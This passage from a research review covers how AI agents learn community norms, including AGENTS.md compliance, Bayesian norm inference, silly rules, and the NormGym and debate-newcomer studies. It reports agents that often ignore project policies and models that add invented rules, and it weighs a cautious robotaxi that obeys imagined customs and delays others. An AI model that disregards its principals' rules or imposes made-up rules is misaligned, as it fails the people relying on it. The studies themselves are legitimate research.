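In these runs, the agents had a link to the documentation and an instruction to consult it first, but they looked for the policies only 28.9% of the time. When the researchers put all the policies in a local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, to about two thirds. Failure to find the rules therefore explained only part of the noncompliance. NormAct's planners likewise often broke a rule that the instruction stated.

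*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports better compliance. Its records of agents at work show that they followed instruction files well and did more testing and exploration as a result, but the files did not significantly improve their success at the tasks. An agent can run a test command named in a file straight away, which may be easier than keeping dozens of style rules in mind while writing code.

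Sometimes the agent cannot access the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected 455 norms about AI use from 102 software communities. Some were in files that agents load automatically, but others were on project websites or in separate repositories that the agent could not reach.

### What the text leaves out

Even an agent that followed every written rule would meet situations the rules don't cover. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts are incomplete. The parties can't foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones is expensive, and a court can't verify some things that matter.

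Contracts don't cover everything, but they work because people read them against a background of law and custom. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the employer would object and that other people would agree with the employer. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background and may knock the vase over. A penalty for broken vases would protect the vase but not other objects in the robot's path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on a community's shared norms.

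One reply is that a few general principles could fill the gaps, especially now that language models can interpret them. A model told to be considerate doesn't need a separate rule about vases. NormAct offers some support, since Gemini 3 Pro often supplied the missing norm once it had a description of the relevant facts.

This reply is convincing when a thoughtful stranger could work out the right behaviour, but much weaker for conventions that could have been different. Dang and colleagues point out that, of two web frameworks, Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask prohibits one. No principle of consideration leads to both rules. Only 12 of the 823 policies closely resembled a policy in another project, although the researchers compared wording, so they would have missed rules that express the same idea in different words.

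Defenders of the reply can say that good judgement includes knowing when to look something up. A careful newcomer to Django would check the contributor guide or recent commit messages before writing one. Stronger models may do this more reliably than those Dang and colleagues tested, which usually didn't look for the guide even when told to. But an agent that looks things up is filling the gap with the project's own practice, which is what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield said it would need.

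## Learning a convention from sanctions and other people's conduct

Newcomers to a workplace or a city rarely get a list of its customs, so they learn by watching what other people do, noticing what draws a frown, and sometimes making mistakes. Researchers call the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and to act on them normative competence. An agent with this ability could learn a local custom on arrival, even if its developer had never heard of it and no recording or rule book covered it.

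### How watching narrows the possibilities

Suppose a newcomer is sitting in a café that has a left, a back and a right door. The newcomer knows that there is a rule about leaving and is considering three candidates:

- Rule A: everyone leaves by the left door.
- Rule B: nobody leaves by the right door.
- Rule C: nobody leaves by the back door.

Whatever the rule is, 90% of customers obey it, choosing at random among the permitted doors. The other 10% choose at random among the forbidden ones. Staff scold everyone who breaks the rule and nobody else. By Bayes' rule,

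*P*(rule | observation) ∝ *P*(observation | rule) × *P*(rule).

The table shows how the probabilities change if the newcomer starts with no preference.

| What the newcomer sees | Rule A (%) | Rule B (%) | Rule C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Three people leave by the left door, and staff say nothing | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| A fourth leaves by the back door, and staff scold them | 80 | 0 | 20 |
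| A fifth leaves by the right door, and staff say nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each exit by the left door has a probability of 90% under rule A and 45% under each of the other two rules, so three such exits make A eight times as likely as either. The scolding rules out B, which permits the back door. The last customer's conduct then rules out A, which had been the most likely rule until then. Only the third rule remains, and the newcomer has identified it by observation alone.

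The calculation assumes that customers have no other reason to prefer a door. If the bus stop is outside the left door, most people will use that door under any of the three rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that allow for this. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of rules, so it learns most about the rules when someone gives up an advantage, for example by walking past the nearest door.

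Their agents lived in a simulated world with apples to eat and a river that needed cleaning. One norm forbade taking apples from someone else's territory. Another required agents in the cleaner's role to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. The agents learned such norms with orders of magnitude less experience than reinforcement learning from sanctions needs, and the norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents. But the researchers supplied the set of possible rules, and an agent can't learn a rule that isn't in the set. Language models might be able to propose the missing rules in words.

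### Silly rules

To find out whether a model can learn a norm, researchers need one that it doesn't already know. They often use what *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls silly rules. Following a silly rule, such as a dress code, doesn't materially benefit anyone else, whereas following an important rule, such as a speed limit, benefits other people directly. People may still care about a silly rule a great deal.

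Their main example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An agent that learned arrow-making by working out what each step achieves would probably not smoke the feathers. But one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers faces mockery and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, which suggests that these steps are norms, not just habits.

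The convention of driving on one side of the road is arbitrary but not silly in this sense, because a driver who follows it avoids crashing into other people. A newcomer can't work out either this convention or a silly rule from general principles.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help a group because they give members more chances to see whether people still enforce rules. In their simulations, groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on members were more likely to survive unfounded doubts about enforcement. These groups also broke up sooner when enforcement had become too rare for membership to be worthwhile.

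### Early work with public sanctions

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train agents that gathered berries of 24 colours, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later, and agents without a taboo never learned to avoid it. In other runs, the simulation marked any agent that ate the poisonous berry and rewarded agents for punishing marked ones. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, gave agents more practice at punishing violations. They became better at avoiding poison than agents with only the first taboo, and midway through training their groups earned more overall. The marks showed which agents had broken a taboo, so the agents didn't have to discover the taboos themselves.

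In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to learn what counted as an offence. Each agent saw every sanction in the group, trained a network to predict what the group would punish, and earned extra reward for punishing in line with the prediction. This helped groups agree on which colour of berry to plant, although some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite. In a second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did worse than agents that had access to all sanctions.

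The researchers had to stop training the prediction network after a fixed period, because groups did worse when it kept learning. This may be because, once the agents stopped committing an offence, the network received no more examples of it and no longer classified it as an offence. Training also took hundreds of millions of steps, far more than a newcomer to a real community would have.

### NormGym

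Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents just 200 steps in *NormGym*, a test in which a newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents, each wearing one of three shirt colours. The café has one hidden norm from a set of 50. Some norms restrict where agents may go, for example by banning them from leaving through a certain door. Others allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require a zigzag queue, or assign seats by shirt colour.

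Scripted programs control the other agents, at least one of which ignores the norm. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. At every step, the newcomer chooses a move and writes down its guess at the norm. It then keeps its final guess for six test episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. In each test, it has to reach a target and then leave, and the researchers arranged the episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

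The table gives the percentage of café tests in which the newcomer reached both goals without a violation.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
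| Best person for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

The tasks themselves were easy for Claude Opus 5, which achieved 95.7% of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. What the models learned carried over fairly well to new places, where Opus 5 scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%.

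The human figure is based on the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person would do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, an average of about four people per norm.

Li and colleagues also trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent on each norm for a million steps. The better of two designs succeeded in only 12.7% of the café tests. These agents lost 20 points for a violation and gained 10 for a goal. In about a fifth of the tests, they only waited. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm.

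### Why the models learned little from others

The language models' guesses about the norms improved mostly in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept breaking norms without learning much more. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, score how close each guess was to the true norm, and compared the scores before and after different events. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

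In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none of those moves drew a red cross. A single unpunished exit was enough to eliminate rule A in the café example, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept its rule until it received a penalty itself.

Newcomers are partly justified in weighing these sources of evidence differently. A compliant act usually fits several candidate norms, so it should change a newcomer's guess only slightly. A newcomer's own violation is especially informative because it often happens when they were trying to comply but had the rule wrong. Someone else's violation may only confirm what the newcomer already thought.

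The test also made the newcomer's own violations easier to notice than other agents' violations. The prompt reported the newcomer's violations in words, and its memory recorded them. Other agents' violations appeared only as red crosses in the picture and weren't listed in the memory, so a model with poor vision or a short memory could have missed them. This doesn't fully explain the 173 moves, since the text gave the other agents' positions at every step, but the model still had to read their shirt colours from the picture. A version that reported everyone's violations in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

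Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. People also learn how to punish by watching others, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

The models' final guesses also contained rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis in the true norm. In one case it correctly described how to queue, but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. An agent can pass the test with such extra rules as long as it still reaches its goals, so much of this confusion doesn't show up in the success rate.

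Li and colleagues tried to train the missing skill into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and holding back 17 for testing. The best version learned both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves were violations. Its success rate on the held-back norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, and its accuracy on separate questions about individual moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%. Yet although it could judge moves when asked, its guesses about the norm during the full task still barely changed after it watched other agents.

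### A community that stops answering

Wynn and colleagues used a less informative sanction in a study of debates among language-model agents. Two agents that know a hidden norm discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B. The norm might be to include a lightning-bolt emoji, start with the invented word "gramblix" or replace "and" with "drendal". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." and withhold their reasoning. This penalizes the newcomer because the discussion helps it answer correctly. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more.

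Newcomers given only a memory of the last ten discussions rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Their instructions encouraged them to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage but didn't mention that a norm might be the reason, so they had to realise that there was a norm before they could learn it.

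The researchers then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit makes the message resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule and then applies it.
- The contrastive design compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met a refusal.
- The theory-of-mind design keeps track of what each of the other agents seems to expect.

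Direct Edit was the most reliable, following the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit followed it 63% of the time on Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% on GPT-5 Nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. The contrastive design learned some norms extremely well and others not at all. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was much easier than using a word an exact number of times (61% against 17%). Some differences had little to do with how hard the rule was. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit started messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but started them with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the norm.

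The best design never had to identify a rule, because an agent that copies everything about the other agents' messages will usually copy the norm too. To test for this kind of copying, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or using the word "side". The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it tended to copy. One theory-of-mind newcomer correctly included the lightning bolt in its rule, but also required the star, "side" and another invented word, "velmish". Newcomers designed to pay attention to sanctions copied somewhat less.

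Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside, since it avoids refusals. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer about the limit, and introduced long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet might have no room left for the norm or the answer. Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply with nearly all the designs and models, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

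The newcomers had some of the evidence they needed. If only one of the two other agents adds a star and both still get answers, the star can't be the norm. A newcomer could also leave out one feature at a time to see whether the others stop replying, but an agent that copies everything never does this.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to distract

NormGym included a similar test with a different result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol never identified the habit as the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one of those, the habit still affected its guess, because it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

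The most obvious explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in the community-debate study. In that study, however, Gemma 4 31B followed norms best and still copied heavily, so more capable models do not always copy more selectively.

The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already scored 100% on all eight, compared with 44% overall. A habit would probably do more harm on norms where the model was less reliable.

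The feedback also differed. In NormGym, the model was told that a norm might apply and what a red cross meant. The cross appeared immediately after a single move. In the debate, a refusal applied to a whole message, which might differ from an acceptable one in dozens of ways. But every scripted agent in NormGym had the habit, which should have made it harder to dismiss than a habit only some agents have.

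Finally, the two studies measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, while Li and colleagues checked whether the agent still succeeded and whether it named the habit as the norm. An agent that paused after every move for no reason could still pass if it reached its goals in time. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate and counting copied habits in NormGym would help separate these explanations.

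### When a violation can injure someone

NormGym deducts 20 points for a violation, but a real car that learned the Pittsburgh left by violating it would set off at the green light and hit an oncoming car turning left across its path.

Suppose a city has ten customs that a robotaxi doesn't know, the car needs three violations to learn each one, and one violation in 1,000 injures someone. A single car would make 30 violations, with about a 3% chance of injuring someone. If 1,000 cars each learned separately, they would make 30,000 violations and cause about 30 injuries. If they shared what they learned, the whole fleet might make only 30 violations in total. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a database of sanctions would let cars adapt to the driving customs of different cities.

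Learning from other people's mistakes would be even safer, because those mistakes happen whether or not the car is there. The models' weakness at learning from others therefore matters a great deal for physical agents.

An agent can follow a custom before it is sure that the custom exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe two ways to do this. The agent can follow every norm whose probability is above a threshold, or it can pick a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follow that set for a while, and then pick again. Random selection helps the agent explore, but it will sometimes leave out a norm that protects people.

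The right threshold for waiting depends on the stakes. If waiting loses 1 point and breaking a real custom loses 1,000 on average, the agent should wait whenever the custom has more than a 0.1% chance of existing. But a car with a threshold that low would obey almost any custom it could come up with. If it invented as many rules as Opus 5 did in the café, it would wait for people who weren't expecting it to and hold up everyone behind. Caution can spare an agent from having to learn some customs by breaking them, but only if the agent can also discard rules that other people plainly ignore.

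### What honks and silence leave unclear

Sanctions in NormGym are immediate, public and always correct. Suppose the café's staff scold only half of the people who break the rule. After three exits by the left door, someone leaves by the back and staff say nothing. With perfect enforcement, the newcomer could be certain of rule B, but now B has a probability of only 64% and A still has 29%. If staff scold one offender in ten, the figures are 50% and 40%. The newcomer needs more observations and some idea of how strict the staff are.

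Silence is even harder to interpret on the road. Vinitsky and colleagues' model treats every moment when a driver could honk but doesn't as approval, but a real driver who stays silent may be patient, distracted, or too busy braking to honk. The family who jumped back from a self-driving car also gave it no honk to learn from.

A honk is ambiguous too. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk to warn others of danger as well as to tell them off. People can usually tell which from the context, but a self-driving car would also have to identify whom the honk was for and which action prompted it.

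The person honking may also be wrong. A robotaxi in Pittsburgh might correctly wait at a green light for an oncoming car to turn left, and a visitor behind it might honk because they don't know the custom or can't see the turning car. If the robotaxi treats every honk as a correction, it will learn to set off sooner. To avoid this, it would have to consider what the honking driver could see and whether they knew the custom.

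Disapproval in conversation can be subtler than a honk. *SCENE* (2026) describes a test in which an agent joins a group chat with a hidden norm. In one example, a group of friends prefers to respond to bad news with jokes. If a newcomer offers earnest sympathy, the others may turn it into a joke, ignore it or gossip about it later. Nobody explicitly tells the newcomer that it has done something wrong, so it first has to notice that itself.
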